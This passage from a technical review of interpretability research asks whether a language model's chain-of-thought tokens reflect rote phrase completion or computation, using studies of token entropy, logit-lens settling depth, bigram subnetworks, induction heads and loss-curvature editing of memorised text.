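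Both parts of that result can be true because planning tokens are rare. If a chain of 1,000 tokens has 40 planning tokens, and 25 of them are among the 300 most uncertain tokens, those 25 are 62.5% of the planning tokens but only about 8% of the uncertain ones. A reader who treated every uncertain token as a decision would therefore usually be wrong.

The definition of planning relies on phrases that recur across many solutions. It misses plans in unusual words, so the true share may be higher than 10%. It also counts stock phrases as planning, and the words in these phrases can be routine even when the phrase states a decision. For example, after "let's try a different", the word "approach" is nearly as predictable as "step" is after "step by", although the whole phrase announces a change of method.

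Huang and colleagues argue that low probability in a sampled token marks a change of direction better than high entropy does. Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution, so it can be low even when the model samples an unlikely token. If a model gives "so" a probability of 0.98 and "wait" 0.02, the entropy is only about 0.10 nats. The model will still sample "wait" one time in fifty, and the reasoning may then change direction at a position that a search for high entropy would miss.

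To compare the two measures, the researchers took the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability and the 1% with the highest entropy from a 14-billion-parameter base model at the start of its reinforcement learning. The low-probability tokens often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", while the high-entropy tokens were mostly formatting marks and common terms such as "sqrt" and "times". In the word lists of Wang and colleagues, "wait" had one of the highest average entropies. The two findings seem to conflict but may both be right, because Wang and colleagues used a model already trained to reason and averaged entropy over all occurrences of a word.

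Low probability is an imperfect sign too. Huang and colleagues found stray line breaks and irrelevant words among the improbable tokens, and had to filter some of them out to keep their training method stable. They also found that after standard reinforcement learning, "wait" and similar words appeared mainly where the model gave them a high probability, which they interpret as a fixed pattern that no longer starts a new line of reasoning. A "wait" in a trained model's output might therefore mark a real change in the reasoning or only repeat a learned pattern.

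Other studies also found that a list of words is not enough to identify the routine ones. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that words with the same stem often occur with both high and low entropy, depending on the context. Training also affects which words are forking tokens. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained models to decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. Models that were first trained on worked examples had forking tokens related to the task, while in models that were not, the forking tokens tended to be general connecting words such as "but" and "because".

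### Separating the connective from the content

Part of the confusion arises because one entropy value combines several choices. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the possible next tokens into connectives and formatting on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If s is the total probability of the connectives and formatting, then

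H = H(connective or content) + s · H(which connective) + (1 − s) · H(which content)

Suppose a model starting a sentence gives "so" and "wait" a probability of 0.25 each and the number "12" a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 1.04, even though the content is already settled, since "12" is the only candidate number. At another position, the model gives "7" and "12" equal probability, and the entropy is 0.693. Ranking by entropy therefore puts the start of the sentence first, although the result is uncertain only at the other position.

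Connectives and formatting accounted for up to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. The share was about 21% in the corresponding general Qwen model and at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. The study tested no model above 3 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to larger ones.

Connectives do, however, carry information about what follows them. Papamichalis and Ruane also measured how much the choice of connective reveals about the next content token. In the R1-trained model, it was 0.81 on the same scale as entropy, more than the information in a coin toss. "Wait" and "so" tend to be followed by different content, though this link is statistical and the connective need not cause the content.

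### Certain and still important

If the tokens a model is certain of were routine, deleting them should do little harm. Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, using six models with up to 120 billion parameters. They kept only part of each chain of thought and had the model answer from what was left. Keeping the most certain or the most uncertain sentences was no better overall than keeping sentences at random. Keeping the most certain individual tokens did beat random selection for most models, but only in mathematics.

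The reason turned out to be numbers. Digits in a mathematical argument usually have low entropy, partly because there are only ten of them, and they also hold much of the content. To separate this from the damage done by leaving unreadable fragments, the researchers copied each kept token's original activations from the full chain into the shortened one. They then measured how much of the chain a model needed on the AIME problems of 2025 to retain 90% of its accuracy:

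| Tokens kept first | Share of the chain needed |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 22% |
| Random | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | 70% |

The tokens a model is certain about therefore include both the most useful part of a chain and some of the least useful. However, the digits themselves may matter less than the table implies, because the activations at a number can contain information that attention has gathered from the surrounding words. The numbers may also include the final answer, which models often state before the end of their reasoning. When Papamichalis and Ruane removed the last sentence and any restatements of the answer from the R1-trained model's chains, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.5% to 41.2%.

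Even if a number affects the answer, the model may have copied it from the question, as with "Dallas" in the earlier example, rather than calculated it. The deletion test does show, however, that low entropy alone is not enough reason to treat a token as filler.

The model's certainty about a token also appears to be a poor guide to how much context it used. Li and colleagues measured how widely the model spread its attention over earlier positions when it wrote each of about 98,000 tokens. This spread correlated only weakly with ordinary entropy (−0.19), so the model can attend to many parts of the text when it is certain of a token and to few when it is uncertain. Attention alone does not prove that a token depended on those parts.

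### Is certainty a sign of rote completion?

Low entropy is typical of both rote phrase completion and computation, which the measure would have to tell apart. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists completing a common phrase and performing a simple calculation as cases where it occurs. A model that multiplies reliably will give "391" nearly all the probability after "17 × 23 =", whether it has calculated the product or memorized it. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that most low-entropy tokens carried out predictable steps, but some were overconfident errors.

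High entropy is no more reliable as a sign of deliberate computation. If "big" and "large" are each 50% likely to come next, the entropy is 0.693 nats. That is enough to put the word in the most uncertain fifth in Wang and colleagues' analysis, even though the choice doesn't affect the argument.

Entropy can still rule out one kind of rote completion. A model that has memorised a phrase with a single ending should be nearly certain of that ending, so a token it is highly uncertain about probably wasn't produced this way. For tokens the model is certain of, word counts can help narrow down which are rote. The model is certain of "by" after "think step", and a table of three-word sequences predicts it too. If the model is certain of "391" but the product appears nowhere in the training data, it cannot simply have memorised the line. The hard cases are tokens like "four" after "two plus two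 is", which the model is certain of and which are both common in print and easy to calculate. Neither STIM nor entropy can show how the model arrived at them, because neither uses anything from the model except its outputs.

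## Do routine words take less processing inside the model?

Routine words take as much arithmetic as any others, because every token passes through every layer, but their predictions may settle at an earlier layer. Words such as "the" and "of" tend to settle early, while recalled facts and the results of calculations tend to settle late. Late settling is only a weak sign of deliberate computation, because it also occurs when a few different words are plausible.

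### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The network gets its raw scores for the possible tokens, also called logits, by multiplying the running total after the last layer by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. The running total is a list of the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this last step earlier:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the running total after layer ℓ, W is the unembedding, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the reading as the prediction the model would make if it had to produce one at that layer. In the Dallas example, the top reading might be "the" at layer 3, "Houston" at layer 18 and "Austin" from layer 24 onwards, in which case the prediction would have settled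 at layer 24.

The model never uses these intermediate distributions. As Barez and colleagues point out, the lens assumes that a middle layer holds information in the format the output step expects, which may be false. It can also miss information that later layers need. For example, "Texas" could be essential for finding "Austin" even if it is never the lens's top reading.

Early layers are the hardest to read. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compared the plain logit lens with the tuned lens, which first applies a correction, A·h + b, to the activations h. Researchers train a separate A and b for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. In the early layers, most of the plain lens's top readings were rare tokens, from outside the thousand most frequent, while most of the tuned lens's were among the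 ten most frequent. Gupta and colleagues think the plain lens fails to decode these layers, and that its readings are mostly rare tokens because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them.

The tuned lens might have the opposite fault, since its training could favour common words. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a new version in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most common top reading in the early layers. That makes a simple training bias unlikely, but the readings may still not be the model's predictions. If an early layer contains little usable information, a lens trained to match the final output does best by predicting common words, whatever the network is computing.

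At later layers, the main risk is that the lens misses information the model already has. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the plain lens to check whether a model had reached the correct answer, and compared the results with those from Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model decode it. The two methods agreed on about 75% of reasoning steps, and in nearly all the others only Patchscopes found the answer. A token that seems to settle at layer 30 may therefore have been available at an earlier layer in a form the lens couldn't read.

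### Common words first, revisions later

Gupta and colleagues call their account "guess-then-refine". They gave four base models passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and followed the tuned lens's top reading from layer to layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top readings at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these frequent-token readings and almost all of the first-layer readings that were rarer tokens.

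The researchers also recorded the first layer at which the final token became the top reading. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 for words such as "the" and "a", and close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top reading was about twice as likely to be the final token if that token was a function word or punctuation mark.

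Some of this difference is probably a coincidence. If the early reading is usually "the", it will be right whenever the final word happens to be "the", even if the model needed many more layers to rule out the alternatives. Gupta and colleagues also attribute the early appearance of function words to their frequency. So a very common word that appears at layer 5 hasn't necessarily taken less processing than a noun that appears at layer 20.

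Names are better evidence, because the lens does not show them by default. The models completed facts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer, "New York City", has three tokens. When Pythia-6.9B gave correct three-token answers, the first token first appeared around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A third token such as "City" after "New York" completes a familiar phrase, and third tokens appeared, on average, less than halfway through the network. This is the study's clearest sign that rote completion settles early.

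The same experiment shows that a token can settle late without reasoning. Producing "New" in this example requires recalling only one fact, yet such tokens appeared later than most nouns and verbs. One-token answers appeared much earlier, around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The researchers suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more processing because the model must also anticipate the rest of the name. When the models recalled a wrong fact, however, longer answers took no more layers than short ones.

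Gupta and colleagues also ran an intervention that did not rely on a lens. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, but replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from a question about whether a review was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when the replacement was in an early layer, but wrote "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. The early layers thus seem to determine which kinds of answer are allowed, and the later ones choose among them. The switch happened at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated in three of the four models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where words outside the permitted options, such as "neutral", ranked among the top readings.

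All four models are old, and none was trained to reason in writing. The study leaves chains of thought to future work.

### Counting the tokens that settle late

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned settling depth into a score for a whole chain of thought. Their method has five steps:

1. Use the plain logit lens to read a next-token distribution at every layer.
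2. Measure how far each one is from the final layer's distribution.
3. Find the first layer where the distance is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth.
4. If that layer is in about the last 15% of the network, count the token as a "deep-thinking token".
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of all tokens to get the "deep-thinking ratio".

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q, it is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

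JSD(p, q) = H(½p + ½q) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common.

In a model with 36 layers, the deep region starts at layer 31, because 0.85 × 36 = 30.6 and the method rounds up. Suppose the distances for two tokens are as follows:

| Layer | Distance for "and" | Distance for "13" |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
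| 12 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 |

"And" first reaches the threshold at layer 12, well before the deep region, so it does not count. "13" reaches it at layer 33 and counts as a deep-thinking token. If these were the only two tokens, the ratio would be 50%.

A distance of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard. When the final layer is certain of one token, an earlier layer meets the threshold once it gives that token a probability of about 0.3. The rule also uses the first layer that meets the threshold, even if the distance later rises again. A prediction that meets it at layer 12, moves away and returns at layer 33 therefore has a settling depth of 12. The name "deep-thinking" is too strong, since the method detects only that the readings were still far from the final distribution at layer 30.

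### Does the ratio track accuracy?

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the other two were a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The models gave 25 responses to each question from three sets of competition mathematics and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

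Averaged over the 32 combinations of model and test, the deep-thinking ratio had a correlation of 0.687 with accuracy. Response length had a correlation of −0.594, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often. The ratio's advantage over other measures is smaller than the gap between these two numbers, because preferring short responses would give a correlation of +0.594. The best measure of the model's confidence in its output reached 0.605, and average entropy, with its sign reversed, reached 0.571.

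The individual results also vary a lot. The correlation was 0.974 for the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, but −0.657 for Qwen3 and −0.192 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort on AIME 2024. Each correlation uses five data points, which are the average scores of five groups of responses sorted by their ratio.

Grouping responses can make a weak relationship look strong, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) measured the depth at which the entropy of the logit-lens reading falls below a threshold. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, accuracy rose steadily from 17% in the group with the lowest average depth to 41% in the group with the highest. But a randomly chosen correct answer had a greater depth than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60%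 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The deep-thinking ratio may well have the same weakness.

The correlation also depends on how the distributions are compared. For gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME problems, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.869 when they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 when they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure. They attribute this to numerical instability, which is plausible, but a correlation that changes sign with the formula is not enough on its own to support a measure of effort.

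Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to select answers. The usual method generates many answers to a question and takes the most common one. They generated 48 and took the most common answer among the half with the highest ratios. With gpt-oss-120b, this raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 92.7% to 94.7%. It also halved the computation, because they calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens and stopped generating the rejected answers there. Calculating the ratio from the full text did no better, at 94.0%.

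This result is useful, but it casts doubt on the idea that the ratio measures reasoning. In the two sample answers that Chen and colleagues print, the first 50 tokens mostly restate the geometry problem. A score based on these tokens cannot reflect the effort in the decisive steps. It may instead reflect differences in how the model starts its answer, which then affect how well it continues.

In the same two samples, the wrong answer had a lower ratio of deep-thinking tokens but more of them in total. The correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, which works out to about 710 deep-thinking tokens. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, and ended in a guess. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b. Higher effort improved accuracy but lowered the ratio, perhaps because the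 model spread its work over more tokens. They therefore warn that ratios may not be comparable between different models or settings.

### A number computed once and then repeated

An example from Chen and colleagues bears more directly on the difference between completing a phrase and working something out. For every token in gpt-oss-120b's answer to a science question, they plotted the distance from the final layer. Words such as "and" and "is" settled early, as did the fixed formatting around the answer. Tokens after "+" or "=" settled late, and so did the result, "13", when it first appeared. When the model wrote "13" again later, it surfaced in earlier layers.

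The token is the same each time, so neither its frequency in print nor its part of speech can explain the change. The model probably calculated "13" the first time and then copied it from its own text. The third token of "New York City" also settled early because of what the model had just written, but in that case the preceding words were the start of a familiar name. "13" is not a stock ending for the sentences around it, and the model can repeat it only because the number already appears in the text.

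The repeated "13" depends on a result earlier in the text, so it isn't rote completion in the sense used here. Its early settling shows only that the model had little left to do at that point. The example also doesn't prove that the first "13" was calculated. The model could have recalled it from a similar problem, and the first token of a recalled fact also settles late. One could test whether the model copied the later "13"s by changing the first to "14" and checking whether the others change too.

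### Reasoning, difficulty or competition

Late settling appears to be common in ordinary prose, which counts against treating it as a mark of reasoning. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) gave six open models prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. Hu counted a token as settled at the earliest layer from which the logit lens's top reading remained the final token. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in a base version of Llama 3.1 to 85% in gpt-oss-20b, and was above half in five of the six models. The Llama model had a strong tendency to loop, using only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048, so its low share is consistent with repetition settling early.

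Hu's figures also give an upper limit on how much processing a model could save on easy tokens. Some systems use early exit, which stops the calculation for a token once the prediction seems settled. In the five models that use all their weights for every token, the layers above the average settling point held 7% to 24% of the parameters, so even a perfect early-exit system could skip no more than that on average.

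Some of the late settling comes from close competition between candidates. Hu found that the entropy of the readings usually dropped in the middle layers, before the top choice became final. By then the readings had narrowed to a few tokens, and the remaining layers determined which ranked first. If two words such as "big" and "large" are almost equally likely, a tiny change at layer 34 can swap their order, which would count as very late settling under Hu's rule. Chen and colleagues' measure is less sensitive to this, because swapping two nearly equal probabilities hardly changes the distance between distributions.

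A conflict between a familiar word and an instruction can produce larger changes in late layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that strongly suggest a word the model has been told not to use. In a model with 28 layers, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until about layer 21 and then rose quickly. It peaked around layer 25 and fell again when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model failed. The replacement word must therefore settle very late, although the task involves no sum or chain of facts.

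Late revision can make an answer worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined models counting the characters in words and used the logit lens to find where in the network a correct answer gets suppressed. A token that settles late for this reason would count towards the deep-thinking ratio just as a correct token would.

Some evidence does connect the last layers with reasoning. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal features that were more active when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. In the Qwen3 models, these features were strongest in roughly the last quarter of the layers, where the overall size of the activations also rose sharply. Suppressing the tokens with the largest activations in these layers reduced performance more than suppressing random tokens, which shows that the processing there matters.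 But the size of the activations also correlated with the entropy of the final output (0.52 to 0.67), so it could reflect hard choices between words as well as steps in an argument.

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, identified the tokens whose activations were most closely related to the correct answer, then checked how many were deep-thinking tokens by Chen and colleagues' thresholds. The average was 82% across three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But these answer-related tokens made up only 1% to 10% of all deep-thinking tokens, depending on the model and task. Yauw and colleagues conclude that late settling is necessary but not sufficient for a token to be relevant to the reasoning. "Necessary" is too strong, since 18% of the relevant tokens settled earlier. The 82% overlap is also impressive only if far fewer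 than 82% of all tokens settle late, and Yauw and colleagues themselves say that the measure picks out too many tokens to be informative on its own.

The evidence from training is also mixed. Meng and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems stayed uncertain until deeper layers than their base versions did. This fits the idea that reasoning happens in late layers, but it conflicts with gpt-oss-120b's lower ratios at higher effort. The two comparisons use different measures, and reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while the effort setting changes only its instructions.

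Early settling supports a firmer conclusion than late settling, at least for tokens that the lens does not show by default. The activations at layer 5 can depend only on the first five layers, at the current and earlier positions. If an uncommon token is already the clear prediction there, the model cannot have needed a long series of silent steps to find it, though it may have used results already written in the text. The model could have taken many silent steps before a token settles at layer 33, but the depth alone does not show that it did.

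## Do separate parts of the network handle memorised text and reasoning?

Memorised text and reasoning depend on only partly separate parts of the network. Researchers deleted some components of a model's weights, which almost stopped it from reciting memorised passages while its scores on logic puzzles stayed about the same. But the deletion also made the model worse at arithmetic. In other experiments, the weights behind the simplest next-word predictions were essential for all of a model's output.

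### Storing which token usually follows

Settling depth shows when a prediction becomes readable, but not which weights produce it. The simplest pattern weights can store is that one token usually follows another. Each token starts as a list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no layers between the embeddings and the unembedding. Multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens, so the model can predict only from the current token. This is a bigram prediction, the n-gram case with n = 2.

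A layer can store the same kind of link in its own weights. Let e be the embedding of "to", scaled to length 1, and let u be a list of numbers that the unembedding turns into a high score for "the". If the layer's weight matrix is W = u eᵀ, then for an input x the output is

W x = u (e · x)

The product e · x measures how closely the input matches "to". It is 1 for "to" itself, so the output is u and the model predicts "the". It is 0 for a token whose embedding is at right angles to e, so the link adds nothing to the output for that token. A space with many dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so one matrix can hold many links added together.

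Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, found that MLPs tend to learn links between tokens that often appear together, such as "to" and "the". They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences containing a trigger token. Half the time, the token after the trigger was a filler that was the same in every sequence. Otherwise, the next token varied from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find it in the earlier text. The second layer's MLP learned the filler, and its attention learned to find the other token. Without that MLP, the model gave the token from the text a probability of about 0.98.

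A similar edit also worked on Pythia-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. When the researchers replaced some MLP weights with a simplified version, "the" fell to 0.03 and "Spain" rose to 0.30. On school maths problems, the edit raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt included one worked example. With the standard eight examples, all three models tested did slightly worse, so the edit evidently removed something useful too.

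### Copying from earlier in the same text

It would be too simple to assign rote completion to MLPs and reasoning to attention, because attention can also complete sequences mechanically. Each attention layer contains several units called heads. An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Given the tokens A B C A B, it predicts C in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a different head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of C now holds the information that B came just before.
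2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B attends to positions that follow a B. It finds C and raises that token's probability.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough for copying because the position to copy from and the current position share no information at the start. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but works on the same principle.

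Induction heads work on sequences that never occurred in training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). If a story introduces someone as "Zorvan Pell", an induction head can supply "Pell" after the next "Zorvan", which no table of counts from the training data could do. The head copies the name from earlier in the text and does not derive a new result.

Disabling these heads confirms that they matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped severely in one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

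Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguished attention heads that copy single tokens from those that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. This is good evidence of separate routes for wording and meaning, but it concerns text in the prompt, whereas a passage memorised in training has to come from the weights.

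### A subnetwork that predicts from one token

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for the smallest set of weights that makes bigram predictions by itself. They froze the weights and gave each one a mask value between 0 and 1, by which the search multiplies the weight. They then trained only the mask values, to minimise

loss = mismatch with bigram probabilities + λ × average mask value

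A larger λ favours keeping fewer weights. Training gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, so the final mask either deletes a weight or keeps it unchanged.

The table shows how well the resulting subnetworks matched bigram counts. The correlations compare surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each token. The shares exclude the embeddings.

| Model | Weights kept | Share of weights | Correlation with bigrams | Correlation for the full model |
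|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |

The first MLP layer held the most of these weights. The model seems to start shifting there from representing the current token to representing the next one. In GPT-2 large, the activations entering the first layer needed a median rotation of 70.5 degrees to line up with the final activations, while those leaving it needed 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this rotation, but random subnetworks of the same size did not.

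Deleting the subnetwork made the full model repeat a single common token, such as a line break, instead of producing sentences. Deleting a random set of weights of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

### Necessary for everything

This experiment shows that the model needs these weights to predict text at all, but not that they are responsible for rote outputs in particular. If every prediction has to pass from the current token to the next, deleting the weights that start this change would presumably stop the model from producing either "step" after "step by" or "Austin" at the end of the Dallas example. If the model failed on "step" after a deletion but still worked out "Austin", that would be evidence that the deleted part is devoted to rote completion. Chang and Bergen measured the average loss over all tokens, which cannot reveal such a difference.

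The search can also find bigram predictors that training did not build. With no penalty on size, it found a subnetwork with a bigram correlation of 0.896 in a version of Pythia 1B with random weights. Adding the trained embeddings to that random network raised the correlation to 0.986. The deletion experiment is therefore better evidence than the existence of a subnetwork. Chang and Bergen do not claim that a full model makes bigram predictions as an intermediate step.

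Chang and Bergen's results over the course of training suggest that some weights have more than one function. In Pythia 1B, 500,000 weights gave a correlation of about 0.95 early in training but only 0.92 by the end. They suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions. If so, even the simplest word-to-word links share weights with more complex processing.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

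A different method starts from memorised passages and looks for the weights that they depend on. The loss on a token is its surprisal, so a passage that the model recites perfectly has a loss near zero. Suppose a researcher moves the weights a small distance t in some direction. At a point where the loss is lowest, it changes by roughly

L(t) ≈ L(0) + ½ c t²

where c is the curvature in that direction. Earlier research found high curvature for individual memorised examples. An exact sequence depends on precise weight values, so a small change spoils the recitation and the loss rises steeply. A prediction based on a general pattern usually tolerates more change.

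Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead average the curvature over many passages, which reverses the relationship. Suppose there are 1,000 memorised passages, each with a curvature of 100 in its own direction that affects no other passage. The average curvature in each of these directions is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. A direction that matters for ordinary grammar might have a curvature of only 2 for every passage, which gives an average of 2. A direction that supports one memorised passage is therefore sharp for that passage but nearly flat on average, so the components to remove are those with low average curvature.

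The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For an MLP weight matrix W, record the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to a change there.
2. Average their products to get two matrices, A = average of a aᵀ and G = average of g gᵀ.
3. Find the main directions of each matrix, its eigenvectors: vⱼ for A, with strength μⱼ, and uᵢ for G, with strength λᵢ. Rewrite the weights as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ is the amount of each component in W.
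4. Estimate each component's average curvature as λᵢ μⱼ and sort the components from high to low.
5. Keep components from the top until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if the strengths are 3 and 1 for G and 4 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The first component alone reaches 60%, so the method removes the other three.

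Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25. The split itself doesn't require a list of memorised passages, though they used some known ones to choose the layers and the threshold.

Before removing any components, the researchers compared how strongly different texts activated them. At layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. These are differences of degree, because both kinds of text activated both groups of directions.

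### What the edit removed

The main test used passages from the training data for which the model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. The method reduced exact recitation of these passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The next table gives the share of original performance that remained on several kinds of task.

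| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Two of these rows use the same trivia questions. The edit lowered the model's score from 78.0% to 64.8% when it had to recall the answers, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. So the damage depended mainly on whether the answer had to come from the weights. Accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but on the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies, it fell by 78% of its original level.

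The percentages make the logic results look more convincing than they are, because on some tasks the original model had little ability to lose. It scored 15.2% at tracking seven shuffled objects, where guessing would give about 14%, and 54.0% at judging whether arguments were valid, where guessing would give 50%. The results on evaluating true-or-false expressions are better evidence, because the score was well above chance and rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

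A correct answer from an edited model does not prove that its reasoning survived the edit. Merullo and colleagues print the edited model's solution to "False or not (True) and False" as an example of improvement. The model groups the terms wrongly and evaluates one part as true when it is false, but it gets the right answer because the two mistakes cancel out.

### Why does arithmetic suffer?

One school maths problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models write identical steps and both correctly calculate 80 and 160. For the last step, 20 + 80 + 160, the original model writes 260 and the edited one writes 220. The edited model still set up the right sum but added it incorrectly.

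General damage to the model is unlikely to fully explain the drop in maths accuracy. The curvature edit made ordinary text harder to predict, but a rival method that trains a mask to suppress specific memorised passages did so slightly more. Accuracy on the school maths problems still fell only from 67.5% to 61.0% with the rival method, compared with 44.7% after the curvature edit. Something in the low-curvature components seems to be particularly important for arithmetic.

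Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may rely on weights with a narrow use. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that arithmetic will get worse. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the researchers' employer, Goodfire, compares the result to people's use of memorised multiplication tables.

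*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that another model, Llama 3.1 8B, calculates its answers to some narrow questions. Asked "what month is six months after August?", the model first adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To test this, the researchers copied activations from such questions into unrelated addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model then wrote the hidden sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. Copying the activations for 6 + 8 into a question about months could also make the model answer "February". The answer therefore depends on an intermediate result, as deliberate computation requires.

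The adding takes place mostly in 28 neurons, or individual units, which make up 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The same neurons also help with weekdays and hours, so they work as a general adding mechanism rather than a list of remembered sums.

Most text contains no sums, so weights like these could have low average curvature even if they are used for arithmetic. OLMo 2 may do arithmetic differently, and nobody has shown that the curvature edit removed such a mechanism. But the Llama result shows that weights with a narrow use need not hold memorised answers.

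The curvature method therefore seems to separate widely used weights from narrowly used ones, rather than memory from thinking. Some rote completions survived the edit. The edited OLMo model still continued "The quick brown fox jumps" with "over the lazy dog" and completed the opening of the US Constitution, though it went wrong after "Double, double toil and trouble". These are only a few printed examples, but they suggest that the most familiar phrases may not depend on the components that hold rarer passages. The completion "by step" after "think step" could well survive the edit too.

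### Does the separation appear in other networks?

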